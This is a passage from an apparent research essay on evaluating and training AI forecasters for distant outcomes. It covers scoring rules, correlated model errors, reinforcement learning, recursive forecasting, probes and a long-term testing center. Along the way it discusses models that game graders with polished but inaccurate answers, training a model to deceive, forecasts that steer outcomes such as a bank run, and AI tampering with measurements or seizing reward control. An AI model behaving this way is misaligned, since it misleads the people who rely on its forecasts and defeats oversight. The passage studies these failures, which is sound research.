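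Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing because nobody improves on the previous forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on whether such markets would work in practice, since nothing outside the market fixes the price and it could behave like a bubble. The review describes a market on scientific replications that researchers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected real outcomes to settle it, so the case isn't evidence for self-resolving markets.

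*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that already uses a simple version of scoring against peers. Until a market question resolves, each forecast gets a provisional score equal to its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. This is reasonable shortly before the question resolves, when the crowd usually knows most of the answer. On a question about 2050, it would penalize a system for being right when the crowd was wrong and give a perfect score to a system that copied the crowd.

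### Copies agree too easily

These peer methods all need forecasters with separate information, and copies of one language model have very little. The copies can agree on a wrong answer without communicating. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested two models by comparing each answer with three more answers from the same model to the same question. All three extra answers agreed with the original wrong answer in four of the nine errors examined from a DeepSeek model and two of the eight from a Claude Sonnet model.

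Using models from different companies adds little independent evidence, because they tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on people typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula given earlier for correlated questions, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.3.

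That calculation is too pessimistic because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts chance in the outcomes as shared error. Two forecasters who both correctly give every question a 30% chance would have identical errors, even though neither made a mistake. A clearer sign of shared mistakes is that all three models gave "yes" too much probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

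Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem of luck. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

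Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, judges from different companies share errors about as much as judges from the same company.

If Anna, Bob and Charlie were copies of one model, they could do the same quick search, answer 100 million and collect the prize. A team of 50 copies wouldn't be much better than one at uncovering private information either. If every copy searches in the same way and one has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it stays near 90%, instead of falling to 0.5% as it would if they searched independently. A self-resolving market would have the same problem, since the later forecasters would add almost nothing that could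 correct the earlier ones.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by choosing forecasters that differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combinations for Metaculus questions mixed accurate models whose forecasts were less alike. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts differed from the others. Adding models from more companies may not be enough. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts of 104 soccer matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving forecasters different evidence can also help, and that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of the same model.

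### Training models on one another's answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate, possibly much weaker, model predict what other models answered:

ln(probability of the other answer, given this one) − ln(probability of the other answer)

An honest, informative answer should help a model predict other answers more than a misleading one would, because other honest answers depend on the same facts. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers that scored high on this kind of helpfulness. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied the correct answers. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less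 well.

The questions came from exams and similar tests in 85 subjects, so Qiu and colleagues could check the results against known answers, which don't yet exist for forecasts about 2050. Their proof assumes that the models start from the same beliefs, or that there are many models with varied beliefs. It covers the case where one model lies while the others are honest, and they leave collusion as an open problem. In the training experiment, only one of the four copies that supplied answers was instructed to deceive. If most copies made the same mistake, a copy that repeated it might help predict the others' answers better than a copy that corrected it, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

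## How can a model be trained to forecast honestly when the outcome comes after training?

Most attempts to train AI forecasters use questions that have already resolved. A language model receives information that was available on some past date and produces reasoning and a probability. The training program uses a proper scoring rule to compute a reward from the probability and the outcome, then adjusts the model to make reasoning that earned high rewards more likely. This form of *reinforcement learning* works fairly well for forecasts a few weeks or months ahead. It can't reward a forecast about 2050, because training ends long before then.

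### Learning from resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was −(p − y)², the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 machine-generated questions. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten groups.

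| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After the second experiment, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the accuracy gap between the original model and the market.

News articles can supply more questions than prediction markets. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give an answer and the probability q that the answer is right. A Brier-type score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so the expected score is highest when q equals the actual chance that the answer is right.

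This score gives the model little reason to guess on hard questions. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with an honest probability of 10% earns only 0.01 on average. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting q honestly.

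On 302 questions about events from May through August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size, though some larger models answered more questions correctly. Its calibration also improved on general exams unrelated to forecasting. Training made its forecasts on questions that resolve by 2028 more consistent, reducing violations of the rules of probability by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Nobody can yet check whether those forecasts also became more accurate.

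Leakage can spoil training as well as testing. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained their own answers, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse. One training question can also reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. Turtel and colleagues therefore presented each question only once, in date order. Chandak and colleagues, however, found no notable difference between date order and random order.

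Resolved questions with distant deadlines, such as the one about a civil war in Sudan before 2036, could teach a model that a distant deadline means "yes". Turtel and colleagues describe removing such questions from their test set but not from their training set.

### How a small change in the reward produces overconfidence

These experiments mostly use variants of *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule.

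Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model answers twice, once with 10% and once with 0%. The 0% answer scores 0.01 higher if the event doesn't happen, and the 10% answer scores 0.19 higher if it does. On average, the honest answer scores 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 higher. But dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the two differences equal in size, so training pushes the model toward the 0% answer, which scores higher nine times out of ten.

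*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that standard GRPO makes models overconfident in this way and that leaving out the division restores calibration. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the division changes which probability gets the best reward unless the scores in a group vary by the same amount whatever the outcome. In the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts after standard GRPO were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. One model gave a probability of exactly 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, although it had described the chance as "almost zero" in its reasoning.

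The choice of proper score seems to matter less. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with five proper scores on 7,076 questions. The Brier and log rewards both improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. The log reward gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier reward and 0.110 before training. The main comparison used only one training run per score, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and log training, small differences in overall performance varied between runs.

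### Why rare events teach a model so little

The Brier score hardly penalizes errors in small probabilities, so the rewards from other questions easily outweigh the reward for getting small probabilities right. Forecasting 50% instead of 60% when the true probability is 50% improves the expected score over 100 times as much as forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% when the true probability is 0.1%.

Chance makes this worse when events are rare. The 2026 training runs by Turtel and colleagues made 200 adjustments, each based on 32 questions. If every question had been about an event with a probability of 0.001, about 97% of the adjustments would have been based on questions where no event happened, and would have pushed the forecasts down even if they were already too low. Only about six events in the whole run would have pushed them up.

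Researchers also tend to leave rare events out of training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model to search for evidence before forecasting, but used only questions with market prices between 10% and 90%. Turtel and colleagues (2026), like the earlier *Future-as-Label* (2026), limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. Under the log score, this prevents an enormous penalty for a single surprise, but it also means a model can't score higher by distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

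One alternative is to reward the model for matching a market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available approximation of true probabilities when it doesn't use outcomes. A price of 1% gives the model a target for a rare event immediately, whereas a single outcome is nearly always "no". But the model will also learn the market's mistakes, and prices are least reliable for rare, distant events. Traders have little incentive to correct those prices, since someone who buys "no" at 99 cents on a question about 2050 waits more than 20 years to earn one cent.

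### When a proper score doesn't reward honesty

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster expects to receive the score, wants the highest average score, and can't influence the event. The first two conditions can fail on human forecasting sites. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a top forecaster on whether the US government would sue certain technology companies within four years. The forecaster said a "yes" would bring many points, while a "no" would probably come only in five years, when the points would no longer matter.

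Suppose such a forecaster believes the chance is 20% but gives the score after a "no" only a tenth as much weight as the score after a "yes". By the formula for scores that weight events more heavily, its best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 71%. If the later score, after a "no", gets no weight, its best report is 100%. The forecaster misreports even though the score is proper, because it is no longer maximizing the expected score.

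Averaging scores over time can have a similar effect even if the forecaster is patient. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the rule used by Good Judgment Open isn't proper, and that forecasters can sometimes gain by reporting a probability much higher than the one they believe. For example, a question might stay open for up to two days, with a 10% chance of the event on each day if it hasn't happened yet. The honest forecast on the first morning is 19%. But if the site averages the daily Brier scores, the first forecast counts fully when the event happens on day one and only half when the question stays open. The first forecast with the best expected score is then about 26%.

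Prizes for the top rank also reward extreme forecasts. Suppose ten people forecast an event that has a 10% chance of happening, and nine of them say 10%. If the tenth also says 10%, all ten tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning a random tie-break. If the tenth says 0% instead, that person has a 90% chance of winning outright. Developers who train many versions of a model and keep only the one with the highest score are running the same kind of tournament, even if they train each version with a proper score.

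### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes p, the actual probability becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

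A forecast p is honest in this setting if the AI still believes it after taking the readers' reaction into account. This means f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability the AI gives the event once readers have reacted to p. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% meet this condition. The formula also gives the expected Brier score for any other forecast.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
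|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Lower scores are better, so the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement is dishonest, since the AI's own estimate of the chance is only 95%, and it makes a run far more likely than an honest forecast of 10% would. The AI's score improves because the outcome has become easier to predict, not because the run itself is rewarded.

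Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts can affect outcomes, no strictly proper score reliably rewards honesty. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest. For yes/no questions with a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, one can design a score whose best-scoring reports are as close to honest as desired. But such a score has to punish errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring report under the Brier score differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average (the square root of the summed squared differences).

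Changing how the forecaster learns works better than changing the score. Suppose the AI sets each new forecast equal to the frequency of bank runs that followed its last one, without considering how the new forecast will change that frequency. A forecast that starts below 60% will settle at 10%, and one that starts above 60% will settle at 90%. Both are honest, though bank customers would strongly prefer the first. Training on resolved questions doesn't reward influence either, because a new forecast can't change past events. The danger arises when developers reward forecasts that people read before the event.

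Competition between forecasters may also help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasters who predict what would happen under each possible decision, for someone who then uses the predictions to decide. A single forecaster could steer the decision toward the option that is easiest to predict. If two equally informed forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, an easier option raises both scores equally, so neither gains by steering.

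### Recursive forecasting

Requiem, the model in the Redwood Research story, learned to give polished but inaccurate long-range answers. For models like this, which pursue rewards they receive soon after answering, Arun proposes *recursive forecasting*, which replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. Developers ask the model to predict its own next forecast, score each prediction when the model makes that next forecast, and score the last forecast against the outcome.

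Suppose an election takes place on November 7 and the candidate in question wins.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Scored against | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 40% | The September forecast, 55% | 0.0225 |
| September 7 | 55% | The October forecast, 70% | 0.0225 |
| October 7 | 70% | The outcome, a win | 0.09 |

Each score arrives within about a month, soon enough to influence the model's forecasts. The argument that honest forecasts score best works backward from the election. The October forecast is scored against the real outcome, so the model's best report is its honest probability. The September forecast is scored against the October one, so the best report is the average of the October forecasts the model considers possible. By the martingale property, that average equals its honest probability in September. The same reasoning applies to August.

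The scheme resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method that trains a system to predict a distant reward by moving each estimate toward the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the August forecast, V(s′) is the September forecast, r is any reward received in between, γ discounts later rewards and α is the size of the adjustment. In the election example, r is 0 and γ is 1. If α is 0.1, the August estimate moves from 40% to 41.5%. Temporal-difference learning teaches a system to predict better, which usually takes many repetitions because information about the outcome has to pass back through the chain of forecasts. Arun mainly aims to motivate a model that can already forecast well to do so, which might work the first time. This matters for questions about 2050, which can't be repeated.

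In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) had made a related proposal to use later forecasts from markets or models as training targets.

Recursive forecasting still depends on someone eventually scoring the last forecast against reality. Otherwise, as Arun points out, the model could give any forecast as long as its later ones agreed. Forecasting monthly from now to the end of 2050 would take nearly 300 forecasts, and the model would have to expect developers to keep scoring it honestly throughout. If it expected them to stop, it would have reason to go back to giving answers that only look good.

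The final measurement can also be wrong. Suppose developers ask which technique will best detect misaligned AI systems, and measure success on models they have deliberately misaligned. We should then expect the forecaster to recommend the technique that will do best on those models, even if it fails on systems that became misaligned by accident. Forecasting an AI takeover is harder still, because the AI systems that took over could control the rewards. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that will resolve well before any takeover. The method also doesn't help if the model pursues a goal other than reward, such as pleasing the user, or if its published forecasts change the outcome. Arun warns against training other AI systems to get favorable forecasts, because they might learn to tamper with the measurements.

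### How a small bias grows along the chain

Bias can accumulate if the model prefers certain answers and expects its later selves to share the preference. In a footnote, Arun imagines a model that maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus proportional to the forecast, as an optimist might. If the bonus is b × p and the model expects its next forecast to average m, its best report is:

m + b/2 under the Brier score, and m + b·p(1 − p) under the log score

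The bias grows linearly under the Brier score because each link adds the same amount. Under the log score, it grows exponentially at first, because each link multiplies a small probability by nearly the same factor.

For rare events, the log score can be much safer than the Brier score. Suppose b is 0.02 and the honest probability is 1%. After ten links, the Brier forecast has risen to 11% and the log forecast to only about 1.2%. After 100 links, the Brier forecast has reached 100% and the log forecast about 7%. This assumes that the bonus has the same weight beside both scores.

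Arun expects training to correct such biases, because each one causes an error at the next link. But that error may be hard to detect. If honest forecasts typically move ten percentage points a month, detecting a bias of one point per link with 80% power would take about 800 independent revisions. Mistakes that come from lack of knowledge are less of a problem, because they enter once and don't grow with the length of the chain.

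Nobody seems to have published a test of recursive forecasting, and Arun's post reports no experiment. A first test needn't take years. Researchers could train a model that receives rewards only within a day of answering, have it use daily links to forecast questions that resolve in a month, and compare the results with direct forecasts.

### Training in simulated worlds

A simulator can supply outcomes that would otherwise come too late or too rarely. It can simulate decades in seconds, so researchers can reward a model during training for accurate 30-year forecasts. They can also reward it for matching an event's frequency over many replays. If the true probability is 0.001, 100,000 replays will include about 100 events, give or take 10, which is enough to show whether the model's forecast was too high or too low. The city simulator in ForecastBench-Sim takes a tenth of a second per run,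 so 100,000 replays at that speed would take under three hours on one processor.

Lee and colleagues suggest, as future work, training models on forecasts in the strategy game FreeCiv, because models made the same error in their upper percentiles in FreeCiv and on the measles data. But a model could reduce its errors in the game just by learning how often disasters happen there, which would not improve its forecasts of real disasters.

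*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) offers some evidence that training on an imperfect simulator can carry over to real outcomes. It studied two large supply chains that were switching to new decision rules, for which no real data existed yet. Forecasting models trained on simulations of the new rules made smaller errors on real outcomes than the same kind of model trained on history under the old rules, even though the simulations differed measurably from what happened. A simple correction based on early real outcomes reduced the errors further, especially at short horizons. But supply chains follow rules that their operators know, and the real results arrived soon enough to correct the models, neither of which is true of world politics in 2050.

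Simulation also may not solve Requiem's problem. A model that seeks only early rewards could learn to be accurate in games, where accuracy is rewarded immediately, and still give polished guesses about the real world. Developers would need to check whether it approaches both kinds of question the same way.

### Telling a dishonest forecast from a mistaken one

To tell dishonesty from error, evaluators need evidence of the forecaster's beliefs besides the forecast itself, such as the choices the model makes. Suppose a model assigns each of 200 patients a 30% chance of being ill but recommends treatment for only half of them. If 50% of the patients it recommends treating turn out to be ill, and only 10% of the others, the model had information about the patients that its stated probabilities left out.

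Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this test on four models and four diagnostic tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities didn't. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1. The gap doesn't prove dishonesty, because a model may simply be bad at putting what it knows into a number. Yamin and colleagues also say that a sophisticated deceiver could pass the test. The test needs known outcomes, in this case the true diagnoses, so it can't yet be run on forecasts for 2050.

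Researchers can compare a model's answers to equivalent questions without knowing the outcome. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses pairs of instructions that should lead to the same choice. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability exceeds 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to accept a bet that wins four points or loses one. A forecaster who wants the highest average payoff should switch from no to yes at 20% in every version.

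Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in medicine, a game of hidden identities and the results of social science experiments. For the strongest models, a single number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, predicted most of the answers. The model's stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. The lowest threshold was 5%, so the results don't show whether models are as consistent about risks of one in a thousand.

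A model can also be inconsistent without being dishonest. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to follow. Evaluators should therefore repeat each question before treating a difference as suspicious. A model that consistently acts on a false probability would still pass this consistency check.

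### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates the chance that its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) does this for an 8-billion-parameter forecaster trained on Chandak and colleagues' questions. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its answer was right only 70% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence.

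The probe may have been better calibrated because it was trained on thousands of outcomes and learned to correct the model's overconfidence, so this result doesn't show that the model already held a better estimate. The probe also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did (an AUC of 0.756 against 0.758). The evidence is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe's AUC was 0.783 and the stated confidence's was 0.691. The probe kept its advantage after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the probability, so that model's internal activity contained useful information that was missing from its stated confidence.

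Probes may be more useful for showing what influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's input. In 460 cases the forecast changed by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it normally varies. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. Omitting an influence from the written reasoning needn't be deliberate. When the researchers inserted a false article, the model usually treated it as true and openly cited it.

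A probe for long-range forecasts would have to be trained on short-range outcomes, and it might not work as well on long-range questions. On questions from a news source outside its training data, the probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140. A model whose long-range answers were rewarded only for being persuasive may also never form an accurate estimate for a probe to recover.

Evaluators can look for Requiem's fault more directly by changing what they tell the model about scoring. An honest forecaster should give the same probability whether it expects a grader to judge its reasoning today or a proper score to judge its accuracy later. Yamin and colleagues tried a simple version of this test by telling models that their answers would be scored by squared error. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed no more than when the researchers repeated the original question, while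 Llama's changed considerably more. The questions were about patients whose diagnoses already existed, and nobody has yet tried the test on forecasts that won't be scored for decades.

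## What would a testing center for long-term AI forecasts need?

People can score an AI system's ten-year forecast in 2037 only if someone saves the forecast, the exact question and a rule for deciding the answer today. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) did this for earthquakes. Modelers submitted finished code, the center's staff ran it, and everyone agreed in advance on the earthquake catalog and the tests. A center for AI forecasts would need its own version of each of these, and some are harder to provide.

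*ForecastBench* already provides part of such a center. It is designed to request each dataset forecast at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. Each system answers about 250 single dataset questions every two weeks, so it should produce about 6,500 ten-year forecasts a year. The first, from July 2024, come due in July 2034, but the state of the economy will affect many of the outcomes at once. Teams run their own systems and submit only the forecasts, so the organizers release the 1,000 questions just 24 hours before the deadline to discourage people from answering by hand.

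Other live tests cover much shorter periods. The questions in *Futurex Online*, for example, all closed between August 19 and 25, 2026.

### Keeping a model after its developer retires it

A language-model forecaster consists of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, its search tools and any rule for combining several answers. Changing any of these can change the forecasts, so the center would have to save them all. But developers usually keep the weights private and soon stop offering the model.

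Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 one year after the dates in their version names, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. Models can leave the ChatGPT app sooner, as GPT-5.1 did in March 2026, about four months after its version date, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A two-year test would outlast most of these models.

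The center can still score a saved forecast after the model is gone, but it can't get new forecasts from it. If the center could run a 2026 model in 2036, it could pose ten-year questions that nobody had thought of in 2026. The model's training would have ended too early to include the answers, and the center could restrict it to documents saved in 2026. This would be like testing talkie, but with a model that people had relied on. The center would also have to choose the questions by a fixed rule, as with talkie.

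Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated access after a shutdown, but its deprecation schedule includes no promise to keep weights. In July 2026, campaigners asked OpenAI to promise at least not to delete GPT-4o. OpenAI had not replied by October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

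Keeping a model's weights doesn't guarantee that outsiders can use them. Anthropic says the cost of offering models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* offers programmers access to that retired model on request but doesn't promise this for others. The software around a model changes too. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's programming interface has rejected requests that set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. A test that depended on that setting would no longer run on that version as written.

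The center could avoid these problems with an openly published model by keeping its own copy. For a private model, it could leave the weights with the developer and store a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Leaving the weights with the developer would also limit the number of places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model at all might be reckless. If the weights were not kept, the center would have only the saved forecasts.

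### Who runs the test, and whose data settles it

Developers have financial incentives to exaggerate their models' accuracy, so someone else should run the test. The center would also have to limit entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expects that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Each developer could name one main entry before a round begins, and the center could report any others separately. Every entrant in a round should answer the same questions, because scores from live tests with different questions can't be compared, as Wang and colleagues point out.

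The data used to score forecasts can change during the test. ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, supplies many of ForecastBench's dataset questions. ACLED's *Data update* lists corrections that reduced the number of armed clashes recorded in Brazil. In October 2025, ACLED lost access to a source that had provided about 18% of its data on Cameroon. If the lost reports appeared nowhere else, a true 10% rise in violence there would look like a 10% fall (1.10 × 0.82 = 0.90).

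CSEP dealt with revisions by keeping the original catalog, while ForecastBench scores dataset questions against the latest data. An AI center could do both by calculating the official score from a copy of the data saved soon after each deadline, then publishing a second score if the data changed later.

### Can AI systems decide what happened?

Many important questions can't be settled by checking a database, so someone has to read the news and decide. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI systems both to write the questions and to resolve them. Language models with web search proposed 14,073 questions, and other models filtered these down to 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro system then decided the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the cases where they disagreed.

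An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have had no answer because the named source lacked the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions were unanswerable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

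That is good enough for most comparisons between forecasters, but not for rare events. The expert found one false "yes" among roughly 70 questions whose answer was "no". Suppose the rate of false "yes" answers is 1%, and the center asks 1,000 questions about events that each have a 1% chance. It will record about ten events that happened and ten that didn't, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will appear to have underestimated the risk by half.

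People could fix most of this by checking every recorded "yes". Checking took the expert 13 minutes per question on average, so 20 questions would take a little over four hours. Missed events are harder to find, because a lack of news about an obscure decision doesn't show that nobody made it. For this reason, the Gemini systems wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. This problem matters less for wars and other disasters that everyone would hear about.

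Over ten years, more questions will lose their sources. One of the 100 questions became unanswerable within about 11 weeks because a US government shutdown stopped data collection. If 1% of questions lost their source every quarter, a third would be unanswerable after ten years (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33). A single case can't establish the rate, but it is reason enough to name a backup source and people to settle disputes before the test begins.

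A question's wording can also make the forecasts ambiguous. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030. Its organizers first reported the answers as probabilities, but a member who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid progress" hasn't given rapid progress a 25% chance. The organizers revised the report after readers objected, according to an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

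### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose a center opens in January 2027 with 500 questions that close in three months, 250 that close in two years and 250 that close in ten years. An AI system gives a 1% chance to two fifths of the events in each group. The last column of the table shows how often the center would detect the error if the true chance was 3%, using a test with a false alarm rate of about 5% or less.

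| Answers due | Events given 1% | Expected number if 1% is right | Expected number if 3% is right | Chance of detecting the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 200 | 2 | 6 | 72% |
| January 2029 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 35% |
| January 2037 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 35% |

In April 2027, the center could probably detect a threefold error in the short-range forecasts, but it would have no evidence on the others. In 2029, it would have its first evidence on whether calibration gets worse with time, but it would more likely than not miss a threefold error in the two-year forecasts. In 2037, it could combine all 400 forecasts and detect a threefold error 91% of the time, but only by assuming that the error was the same size at every horizon, which is one of the things the test is meant to check.

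If none of the 100 ten-year events happened, that would favor 1% over 3% by about eight to one. It would also favor 0.1% over 1% by about 2.5 to one, so it wouldn't confirm forecasts of 1%. These figures hold only if the events are independent. If one event doubled the chance of each of the others, from 1% to 2%, the 100 questions would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

The center could learn more from questions about more likely events. If the system gave each of the 150 remaining ten-year events a 30% chance, the share that had happened by 2037 would normally be within about seven percentage points of the true probability. A center should therefore ask most of its ten-year questions about events with perhaps a 10% chance or more. It should ask about events with a 1% chance mainly at short horizons, where it can repeat the test every quarter.

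A testing center should also ask forecasters for the probability of an event by each of several dates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. Scored against the 2040 deadline, the forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if the experts thought the event was equally likely each year until it happened, they gave it only about a 6% chance in the first year, a forecast that would score 0.88.

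The reference forecasts should include base rates for each kind of question and rules that predict no change or continue the trend. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". Only 29% of the questions in the whole test resolved "yes", while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. A center that used 50% as its reference would give forecasters credit for learning that most things don't happen by the deadline.

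### Testing a developer or a method

A system that the center tests in 2027 will probably be out of use by 2037, when its ten-year forecasts can be scored. The results could still matter if the center tested something that stays in use longer than a model.

A testing center could evaluate a developer by testing several of its systems over time. Suppose a company submits one system every January from 2027 to 2035. By January 2037, the two-year forecasts of all nine systems will have resolved, including 900 that gave an event a 1% chance. About nine of those events should have happened if the forecasts were calibrated, and about 27 if the true chance was 3%. That difference is large enough to detect even if the questions are moderately correlated. If the company's systems were calibrated every time, that would be some reason to trust the next one, though a weaker reason if the company had changed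 how it trained them.

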